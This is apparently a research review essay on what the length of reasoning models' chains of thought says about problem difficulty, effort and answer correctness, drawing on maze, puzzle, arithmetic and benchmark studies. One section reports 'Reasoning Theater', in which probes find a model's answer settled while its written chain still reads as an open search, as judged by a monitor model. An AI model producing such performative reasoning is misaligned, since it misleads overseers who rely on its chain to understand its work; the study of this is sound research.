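The 48 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The effort setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic chains, so the three levels were nearly the same test repeated. Some of the differences were tiny. Also, a sum of three numbers is a longer question with an extra step to write out, so almost any model that shows its working would write a longer chain for it.

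The carry is a better test because needing one doesn't by itself make the question longer. Carries clearly slowed people down in sums written with digits (p = 0.007), but not in sums written in words (p = 0.26). The larger model also wrote significantly more when digit sums needed a carry, at all three effort levels. With the two models combined, the difference fell just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08). Chain-of-thought length therefore seems to reflect something about the calculation as well as the form of the question, though the calculation's effect is small.

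Hu and Wang mainly asked whether the match with people depends on the effort level. They found almost identical correlations at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens across problems, while the effort setting caps how many it can use. This is plausible, but the setting hardly changed the length, so it couldn't be expected to change the correlations much, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

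The training-data explanation is harder to rule out, because DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 worked reasoning examples between its two main rounds of reinforcement learning. But if imitation alone produced the match with people, a model trained only to imitate such examples should show it about as strongly. In an experiment that Hu and Wang describe, models trained to imitate the chains of a reasoning model had an average correlation of 0.34 with response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they learnt from. Imitation can evidently produce some of the match, and reinforcement learning seems to add to it.

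### Mazes with a known number of steps

Response times measure how hard a problem is for people. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, instead measured intrinsic difficulty. They trained a model to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and defined each maze's difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve it.

A* works as follows:

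1. For every cell it has found, it records the cost g of getting there from the start and an estimate h of the distance still to go. Here, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.
2. It takes the unexplored cell with the lowest g + h and "closes" it, which means that it explores from there.
3. It "creates" an entry for each free neighbouring cell that it hasn't found yet.
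4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it closes the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, the start is at (18, 11), the goal is at (15, 12) and there are no obstacles between them. The estimated distance from the start to the goal is h = 3 + 1 = 4. A* closes 8 cells and creates 17, for 25 operations in total. Each operation takes five tokens to write down, such as "close 18 11 c0 c4", so the full trace has 125 tokens.

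The researchers used Wilson's algorithm to generate 500,000 mazes, each with exactly one route between any two cells. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch, using no other text, to write the A* trace and then the path. On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly increased with the length of the A* traces.

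The link between difficulty and length disappeared in unfamiliar kinds of mazes, such as cave-like ones with loops. On 100 grids without obstacles, the model produced only 5 valid paths. On some of the easiest of these, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. A correct trace for the example above is more than 250 times shorter than that.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it needs. They think the link between length and difficulty in familiar mazes comes from approximate recall. If this also held for large reasoning models, a long chain of thought might only mean that the problem was unlike the training data.

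The experiment clearly shows that chain-of-thought length does not always track the number of steps a problem requires. It is less clear whether distance from the training data determines the length, because the researchers never measured that distance. They found that length tracked difficulty on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones, which does not show that length grows as mazes become less familiar.

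They also relied on scatter plots and didn't calculate any correlations. For the empty grids, they treated the lack of points near the line where the model's trace is as long as the A* trace as a lack of correlation. But if a model always wrote exactly twice as many tokens as A*, its points would be far from this line and the correlation would still be perfect.

Empty grids also aren't always the easiest problems by the paper's own definition. Every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal lies on some shortest path, so all of these cells have the same value of g + h. In the example, A* closed all 8 of them before it finished. A person would find it trivial to get from one corner of the 22 × 22 open area to the opposite one, but A* needs many operations, because it has to close all 484 cells if it searches the same way.

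The model may not have learnt A*. In a Wilson maze, a search never reaches the same cell by two routes, so the model had no reason to learn to check whether it had already created a cell. It would need this check constantly in an empty grid, and without it a trace could keep revisiting the same cells until it reached the limit. The 32,000 tokens would then come from a broken procedure, and would be weak evidence of what determines the length of reasoning in a model that can solve the problem.

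Differences in training make it even less certain that the result applies to DeepSeek-R1 or its successors. Palod and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning wouldn't change their conclusion, because it usually rewards only the final answer and doesn't directly reward or penalise the tokens before it. But rewarding the final answer can still affect length indirectly, by favouring longer attempts where they succeed more often.

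*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning training fundamentally alters the relationship between length and accuracy. The lower correlations in models trained by imitation also suggest that a model trained without reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how one trained with it behaves. Pretraining matters too, because far fewer problems are completely unfamiliar to a model pretrained on most of the internet. The maze experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that length measures difficulty, but weak evidence about how large reasoning models behave.

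### Steps and states

Even for intrinsic difficulty, the answer depends on what researchers count. *Critical Thinking* (2025) used tasks that correspond to a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its input. A light switch is an automaton with only two states, but working out whether the light is on after 50 flips takes 50 steps. A problem for a machine with a thousand states can take only one step.

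For each problem, the researchers looked for the length of reasoning at which a model was most likely to be correct. This length increased with the number of steps the model had to follow, but not with the number of possible states. A study of these tasks would therefore find that length is related to difficulty if it measured difficulty by steps, but could find no relation if it measured difficulty by states.

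This may also help explain the arithmetic results. Adding another number to the sum, which adds a step, produced the clearest increase in tokens. A carry, which makes a step harder without necessarily adding another one, had a much smaller effect on length.

### What happens when puzzles get too hard

If length rose steadily with the number of steps, it could at least rank problems within one family. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this up to the point where models fail completely. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

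- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** get n pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

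Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Five reasoning models or settings showed a similar pattern. They used more tokens as the puzzles grew, roughly in proportion to complexity, until close to the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero. They then began to use fewer, although most were well below their token limits. The decrease was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

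Among puzzles of one kind, harder puzzles get longer chains of thought as long as the model sometimes solves them. Where success becomes very unlikely, chains get shorter as the puzzles get harder. A chain of moderate length could therefore come from a puzzle that the model solves easily or from one that it has no chance of solving, so length can't always rank even puzzles of the same kind by difficulty.

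The same paper shows why the number of moves doesn't measure difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost perfectly, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They warn that a model's difficulties may depend more on what it learnt than on computational complexity, so they compare sizes only within each puzzle. Their view is close to that of Palod and colleagues, although Shojaee and colleagues studied large pretrained models.

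### Objections to the puzzles

The paper drew a lot of criticism for its broader claim that reasoning models have fundamental limits. One critic, in a post that Conffab republished as *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2026), doubts that puzzles like Tower of Hanoi are useful for testing this claim. Tower of Hanoi has a simple, well-known solution, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder to understand. A large version may therefore test patience and careful copying more than reasoning.

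Could small slips explain the collapse? Suppose a model makes each move correctly with the same probability and solves 95% of the puzzles with 31 moves. Its chance of getting all 255 moves right with eight disks would be

0.95^(255/31) = 0.66.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight or more disks. A constant error rate per move isn't enough to explain this, so the model must have either made more errors per move as the puzzles grew or changed how it approached them.

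The token limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks either. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens, 255 moves need only about 2,550. With 13 disks, the 8,191 moves would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, so results for the largest versions can't show whether a model could have solved them with a higher limit. River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model would fail at those sizes however well it reasoned.

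These objections mainly concern accuracy, but they also suggest a more ordinary reason for the fall in tokens. A model that recognises that a solution takes thousands of moves may describe the method or give up instead of listing every move. That would shorten the chain even if the model had noticed how large the puzzle was. However, one result is evidence against a lack of persistence being the whole explanation. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. A weakness in carrying out long procedures would explain this at least as well.

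Training may also do little to make models persist. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives all of them an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem about whether it should have continued longer. This could explain a lack of persistence in R1, but nobody has tested whether it causes the shorter chains.

The models in this experiment all date from early 2025, and newer ones may fail only at larger problem sizes. Their chains of thought would then also start to shorten at larger sizes, so a problem in the reversed range for one model could be in the normal range for its successor.

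Other work describes a milder mismatch in ordinary problems. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025), which Vankov and colleagues cite in support of their criticism, argues that models write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues also saw too much writing on easy problems. In small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the correct solution early and then continued to explore wrong ones. Under these conditions, harder problems can still get longer chains on average, but the lengths will differ by less than the problems require.

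## What does a long chain say about the answer it ends in?

Harder problems usually get longer chains of thought, but this doesn't show whether a long chain is more likely to end in a wrong answer than a short one on the same problem. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one many times each, with these invented results:

| Problem | Length of correct runs | Length of wrong runs | Share correct | Average length |
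|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 90% | 1,100 tokens |
| Hard | 8,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 40% | 10,400 tokens |

The average for the hard problem is 0.4 × 8,000 + 0.6 × 12,000 = 10,400 tokens, more than nine times the average for the easy one, so length separates the two problems well. Within each problem, the wrong runs are longer than the correct ones. But a correct chain on the hard problem, at 8,000 tokens, is four times as long as a wrong chain on the easy one. The length of a single chain therefore does not reliably show whether its answer is correct, and it is more informative when compared with other attempts at the same problem.

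### The shortest of several attempts

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for four open reasoning models. The researchers sampled 20 chains for each question and calculated the accuracy of the shortest, a random one and the longest. The table shows averages over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

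| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The longest chain was clearly the worst choice for every model. The researchers excluded chains that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so cut-off answers can't explain this. The advantage of the shortest chain over a random one is less certain. For QwQ-32B, it was two problems out of 90. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, R1-0528's shortest chains were slightly less accurate than randomly chosen ones (75.8% versus 76.2%).

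Hassid and colleagues also sorted the mathematics problems into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. The lengths for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B resemble those in the invented example:

| Problems | Correct runs | Wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,900 tokens | 13,700 tokens |
| Medium | 10,900 tokens | 17,300 tokens |
| Hard | 14,400 tokens | 15,800 tokens |

Wrong runs on easy problems were almost as long as correct runs on hard ones, so someone who knows only that a chain is 14,000 tokens long can't tell which kind of run it came from.

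On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, correct runs were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer in all four models. These questions have four options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect runs that end in a lucky guess to be shorter than runs that end in an unlucky one.

The words in a chain, as well as its length, can indicate whether its answer is correct. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 95 such words in its correct mathematics chains and 352 in its wrong ones. Longer chains have more room for these words, but even among chains of similar length, the correct ones nearly always had fewer. R1-0528 was an exception on mathematics.

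Other tests of hedging words gave mixed results. On ARC's grid puzzles, Wang found more hedging words per 1,000 characters in wrong chains than in correct ones, after controlling for length, model and puzzle. On a second task the difference was unclear. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that the number of hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 well, but not after correcting for length.

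A model may write more because it is already lost, so these comparisons don't show that stopping sooner would have made a wrong chain right. Training on shorter chains is a more direct test. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B write ten chains for each of 1,000 problems, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest chain for each problem, a random one or the longest. On the mathematics competitions, training on the shortest chains gave a score of 57.9%, compared with 56.3% for random chains and 56.0% for the longest. The gain from short chains is small, and it may come from accuracy rather than brevity, because the shortest chains were probably correct more often.

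### Chains can also be too short

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When More Is Less*, argued that accuracy first rises with chain length and then falls. According to *ShorterBetter* (2025), they supported this with experiments and theory, and very long chains do worse because errors accumulate. Hassid and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also found that the best range of lengths depends on the difficulty of the question.

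The best length seems to depend on the model too. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that larger and more capable models need shorter chains, and cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in support. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) makes the same prediction from a different theory.

A simple calculation shows how such an optimum can arise. Suppose a model of ability M splits a problem of difficulty T into n steps. Each step has a fixed probability c of a slip, plus a probability (T/(nM))² of failing because the step is too big. The expected number of mistakes is

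n · [c + (T/(nM))²] = cn + T²/(M²n),

which is lowest when n = T/(M√c). If c is 0.01 and T equals M, the best number of steps is 10. A problem twice as difficult needs 20 steps, while a model twice as able needs only 5. With fewer steps than this, each one is too hard, and with more, the slips add up. The calculation leaves out self-verification, which can repair mistakes and makes up much of a real chain.

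In the most detailed test of how the effect varies with difficulty, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500 from three Qwen3 models. They expressed each length as

z = (L − μ) / σ,

where L is the length of the response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. They then grouped the questions by how often the model solved them.

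Length mattered mainly for questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest when z was close to zero or slightly below it, and much shorter or longer responses were less accurate. On easier questions, accuracy dropped only slightly in very long responses. On harder ones, it was low at every length.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since accuracy can't vary much with length on a question that a model almost always solves. But it also means that length can rarely help to choose between attempts when the model solves most of the test. For Qwen3-8B, only 23 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 were in the middle group, though the share would presumably be larger on a harder test.

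The finding also qualifies the advice to prefer the shortest chain, because a chain can be too short even among attempts at one question. QwQ-32B's accuracy declined slightly when Hassid and colleagues picked its shortest chain from a larger number of samples. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which tested older models such as GPT-4o with many different prompts, describes a token threshold. With two exceptions, the prompts that led to more tokens than the threshold gave the right answer, and the others didn't.

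### Length compared with stated confidence

Users often have only one attempt from the model. To judge whether the answer is right, they could ask the model how confident it is or look at the length of the chain. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* compared these two methods in six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, using ten datasets.

The measure was AUROC, which for length is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer chain than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In every model, the average AUROC for length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the average for stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC for length averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on SuperGPQA's exam questions to 0.81 on TriviaQA's trivia questions.

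The researchers then combined length and stated confidence by rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and adding them. In the four larger models, the sum was the best of the three measures in 110 of 120 cases, so the two signals must contain partly different information. Length is also more practical to use because the user doesn't need to change the prompt.

Much of this score could come from differences between questions. Suppose that in the invented example every easy run took 1,100 tokens and every hard run 10,400, whether right or wrong. Length would then be no help in telling which attempts at a given problem were correct. But with equal numbers of runs on each problem, the AUROC would still be 0.77, because most wrong answers come from the hard problem and most correct ones from the easy problem.

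*Trace Length* addressed this by using GPT-4o's judgments to sort 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels. Length did better than chance within each level. This only partly solves the problem, because questions at the same level may still differ in how hard they are for the model being tested. The comparison of 20 chains per question is better evidence that length is informative within a single question.

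*Trace Length* also reports that the signal appears only after reasoning training. Althoubi disputes this with results from eight models, some with reasoning training and some without. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC.

Althoubi suggests that the answer format may explain the disagreement. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. *Trace Length* used mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, to which models without reasoning training give responses of similar length.

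Guessing also limits what any signal can achieve on multiple choice. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it couldn't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

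Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions correctly, so K is 0.18 and the limit on AUROC is about 0.73. An AUROC of 0.6 on such a test is therefore a better result than it would be if the limit were 1.

On some tasks, length is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, or longer chains are more often correct. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise idioms. The correlation between length and correctness ranged from −0.31 to +0.13 across models and datasets, with no consistent pattern. The researchers checked samples of the three larger models' answers that had been marked wrong and judged a third to 60% of them valid, so faulty answer keys may have hidden part of any link.

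In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models scored modestly better when their chains were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false causal links, was 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its chains and 0.58 in the longest quarter. A text can contain many causal links, so the longer chains may have scored better because they covered more of them.

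### How training can lengthen wrong answers

Wrong chains may be long partly because GRPO divides each penalty by the length of the response. A penalty of 1 works out to 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token response but only 0.0001 in a 10,000-token one.

The total is the same, but the difference matters because training adjusts the probability of each token. Suppose a model sometimes fails a problem with a 1,000-token guess and sometimes with a 10,000-token ramble, depending on one early token. Training penalizes the token that leads to the guess ten times as much as the token that leads to the ramble. Over time, a larger share of the wrong answers will be long.

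Several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm, have the same bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that they perform the same division, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because all texts are packed into blocks of the same length.

Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes the division, so each token of a wrong response gets the same penalty however long the response is. In their experiments, this stopped wrong responses from growing longer and longer. DAPO, another training method, calculates the loss over tokens rather than over responses, which also avoids giving the tokens of long responses less weight. But the training formula of He and colleagues from 2026 still includes the division.

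Removing the division doesn't remove the link between length and errors. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B with both algorithms. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to 0.59 with either algorithm. The increase is small and comes from one model after only 200 training steps.

A larger model, Skywork-OR1-32B, showed a wider length gap between correct and wrong chains, even though its training also left out the division. However, it was built on a model that had learnt from DeepSeek-R1's chains, so it may have inherited some of the bias. The division probably exaggerates the link, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

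Rewarding short chains directly can backfire. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

r = y − L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length and L_max is the maximum length. The chains became shorter at first, but then the average rose again, mainly because wrong responses grew longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. When they rewarded long chains instead, the later growth came with more repetition.

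An alternative training method, CARE, samples 16 responses to a question and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It then rewards shorter responses if the shorter half was more accurate, rewards longer responses if the longer half was, and ignores length if the two were equally accurate. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks after training with CARE, compared with 54.8% after ordinary GRPO, and used 11% fewer tokens.

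### Ranking, flagging and stopping

The best-supported use of length is to choose between several attempts at one problem. In the invented example, the shortest of three attempts at the hard problem is correct unless all three are wrong, so choosing it gives the right answer with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. A majority vote would be right only 35% of the time if the wrong attempts all agreed.

Real lengths overlap, so the gains are much smaller. Hassid and colleagues tested a method that starts several attempts in parallel, stops the rest once three have finished, and takes a vote among those three. It was consistently more accurate than an ordinary majority vote for the same number of tokens, and up to 33% faster. Using only the shortest chain worked well with few attempts, but with more attempts majority voting did better in three of the four models.

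Keeping every attempt and giving some votes more weight doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighting, based on length, token probabilities and other signals, with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the parallel method, which discards the longer chains. Neither approach can help when every attempt is wrong.

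Length is less reliable for flagging a single doubtful answer. In the invented example, a threshold of 5,000 tokens would flag every attempt at the hard problem, including the correct ones, and miss every wrong answer to the easy problem. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer by length.

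A threshold also needs testing on the model and the kind of question it is meant for. *SELFDOUBT* describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models. In Althoubi's experiments, the AUROC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on four other benchmarks than on MATH-500, a larger drop than for most other signals. Two of the four were multiple choice, and that format probably caused some of the drop.

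Irrelevant context can make chain length a misleading signal of whether an answer is correct. With Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter chains on GPQA-Diamond and was less accurate, so a user who trusted short chains would have trusted these answers more.

Stopping early carries a similar risk if the limit is the same for every problem. In the example, a cap of 5,000 tokens would cut off every correct attempt at the hard problem but no wrong attempts at the easy one. Basing the limit on other attempts at the same problem avoids this. Hassid and colleagues tested such a limit by running attempts one after another and stopping each new one once it became longer than the shortest few so far. This saved fewer tokens than running the attempts in parallel, but it was still more accurate than majority voting when few tokens were available.

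## Are tokens spent on distractors real effort?

Suppose a note about Lena's pencils makes a model write 1,500 extra tokens. Whether those tokens are effort depends on whether "effort" means the computation the model uses, the computation that changes its answer, or the computation the problem needs.

Every token takes computation because the model runs all its layers to produce it, and "the" takes about as much as "48".

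All tokens spent on a distractor use compute, but only some affect the answer. Suppose the model calculates that Lena has 46 pencils left, then writes that the question is about Mara and correctly answers 39. If it would have answered 39 anyway, the calculation used compute without affecting the answer. If it answers 46 instead, the calculation changed the answer from right to wrong.

The computation the problem needs is whatever this model must do to get the right answer reliably. For Mara's pencils, that is a multiplication, a subtraction and perhaps a check. Calculating Lena's total is not part of the needed computation, even when the model gives that total as its answer. A token count measures only the computation the model does. *Position* (2025) argues against describing these tokens in human terms and criticises work that equates chain length with thinking effort.

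### Two kinds of irrelevant text

Because a distractor leaves intrinsic difficulty unchanged, it offers a simple test of what length measures.

| Added text | Chain length | Accuracy | Could length track model-relative difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the question | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Unrelated to the question | Usually falls | Usually falls | No, it moves the wrong way |

With similar distractors, such as the hard negatives in NoisyBench, a longer chain could mean that the model finds the problem harder. But the extra tokens aren't necessarily useful. The model could be using them to try to deal with the distractor, or they could be how the distractor leads it to make a mistake.

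When *Reasoning Shift* put Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b failed about twice as often on GPQA-Diamond but wrote about a third as much. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's chains became 16% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 89.6%, so its chain length tracked neither kind of difficulty.

Finding the relevant text is arguably part of the task, so a distractor makes the problem intrinsically harder. This could justify a few extra tokens to rule out the note about Lena. It can't explain why the chains were shorter with Shakespeare, because the plays could only have added work.

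### Reading the answer before the chain ends

To find out whether later tokens change the answer, researchers can check whether the model already has one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this at many points in each chain, using three methods:

- **Probe:** a small trained predictor reads the model's internal activations so far and predicts which option it will choose.
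- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut off the chain and make the model choose an option immediately.
- **Monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the chain so far and reports whether it has settled on an option.

If the probe and forced answering recover the final answer long before the monitor does, the answer is already available inside the model while the chain still reads like an open search. The researchers call this performative reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, and on the harder GPQA-Diamond.

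In one example, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% confidence to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Boppana and colleagues measured this across many chains by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during each chain. A difference near 0 means the two rose at similar rates.

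| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe was already accurate at the start, so the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, both started with low accuracy and improved together, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

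The measure compares slopes, so a constant gap in accuracy between the probe and the monitor doesn't affect it. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and the monitor's from 30% to 70%, the difference in slopes would be 0 even though the probe was 20 points ahead throughout.

Stopping generation as soon as the probe is confident shows how many tokens were unnecessary. With a 95% confidence threshold on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% and used 50% fewer. The figures are uncertain because the paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively.

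A model may still change an answer that a probe can read early. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was right for Python 2. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3 and corrected its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have kept the mistake, so the later tokens were needed here, although similar tokens in many other chains were not.

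How early the probe can read the answer also depends on the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model can therefore need a long chain for a question that a large model can answer with almost none.

The method has only been tried on multiple-choice questions, where the probe predicts one of four options. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Forced answering is better evidence on this point because the model itself has to produce the answer. Forced answering showed the same contrast between the two sets of questions. None of the prompts contained distractors.

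### Replacing steps in the chain

A chain that continues after the first answer could still be useful if it catches mistakes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did after stating an answer to a mathematics problem. The checks that followed fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all formatting errors. They fixed none of QwQ's and turned three correct answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

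By this measure, most of the checking was computation spent without changing the answer.

Better checks could correct more errors. The researchers took 62 chains in which a model had failed to correct its answer, cut each one after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error and change its approach. This corrected 43 of them. But they tried the prompt only on wrong answers, so the test didn't measure how many correct answers it would spoil. MiniMax-M2, a newer model, checked its work more effectively without the prompt.

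They then measured how necessary each step was in the chains for ten questions. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, let the model continue from there and checked whether it still reached the correct answer. A step scores high if replacing it consistently leads to a wrong answer. The average score was 0.41, which suggests that many steps were dispensable.

After the researchers removed steps with low scores, the average rose to 0.88, but some rise was almost guaranteed because removing the lowest values raises any average. The test used only ten questions, so it shows that a chain can contain a lot of unnecessary text, but not how much is typical.

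Replacing a step is a demanding test because an incompatible step can mislead the model. If the model recovers, the original step probably wasn't essential, but a failure doesn't show that it was, because the false replacement could be the cause.

### Reasoning about a different maze

When researchers remove or replace text, they assume that its meaning shows what it does for the model. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this with maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics*. As in *Performative Thinking?*, they trained small models to write the steps of an A* search and then a path. For one model, they swapped the searches among the training problems, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the search for a different maze.

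| Text before the path in training | Familiar kind of maze | Cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct search | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| The search for a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search for the maze it was given, yet it found slightly more correct paths than the model trained on correct searches. After reinforcement learning, it solved 99.5% of the familiar mazes, compared with 89.6% for the other model.

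These tokens were useful, since a model trained without them solved only 10.0%, but their apparent meaning was irrelevant. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one step to the next, and argues that their role can differ from what the words mean to a reader. On this view, a sentence about Lena could help the model solve Mara's problem, but a reader couldn't tell that from the chain.

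There are good reasons not to apply this directly to distraction in large models. The small models learnt from the start to solve one maze while writing about another, which no ordinary reasoning model learns to do. Training on any search, even for the wrong maze, may also have taught them something about mazes that the model trained only on paths did not learn. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a small share of the searches, accuracy fell, and it recovered only as the share grew. A reasoning model that occasionally digresses seems closer to this mixed case. However, the researchers got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model.

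They also measured a pattern that *Performative Thinking?* had shown only in scatter plots. For the model trained on one kind of maze, the rank correlation between chain length and the number of A* operations was 0.98 on new mazes of that kind and 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind.

Some tokens seem to matter mainly because they store results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed every token that was neither a number nor a symbol and found little effect on performance. In Mara's problem, this would leave "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 9 = 39". But it would also leave "6 × 10 = 60" from the calculation for Lena and delete the words explaining that Lena is irrelevant, so the remaining tokens wouldn't show which results the problem needs.

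### How late a token settles

A different approach looks at how the model produces each token. All its layers run every time, but the prediction may be nearly complete long before the last layer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, therefore measured how late each prediction settled:

1. They turned the internal state after every layer into probabilities for the next token, as the model normally does only after the last layer.
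2. They compared the probabilities p at each layer with the final probabilities q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is entropy. It is 0 when p and q are identical.
3. They recorded the first layer at which the divergence fell to 0.5 or below.
4. If this happened only in about the last 15% of layers, they counted the token as a deep-thinking token.

In a model with 36 layers, a deep-thinking token is one that settles at layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" often settled early, while the numbers after "=" settled late. An answer repeated later in the chain tended to settle at an earlier layer. In the pencil problem, the first "39" would probably count as a deep-thinking token, but a "39" in the fourth repetition might not.

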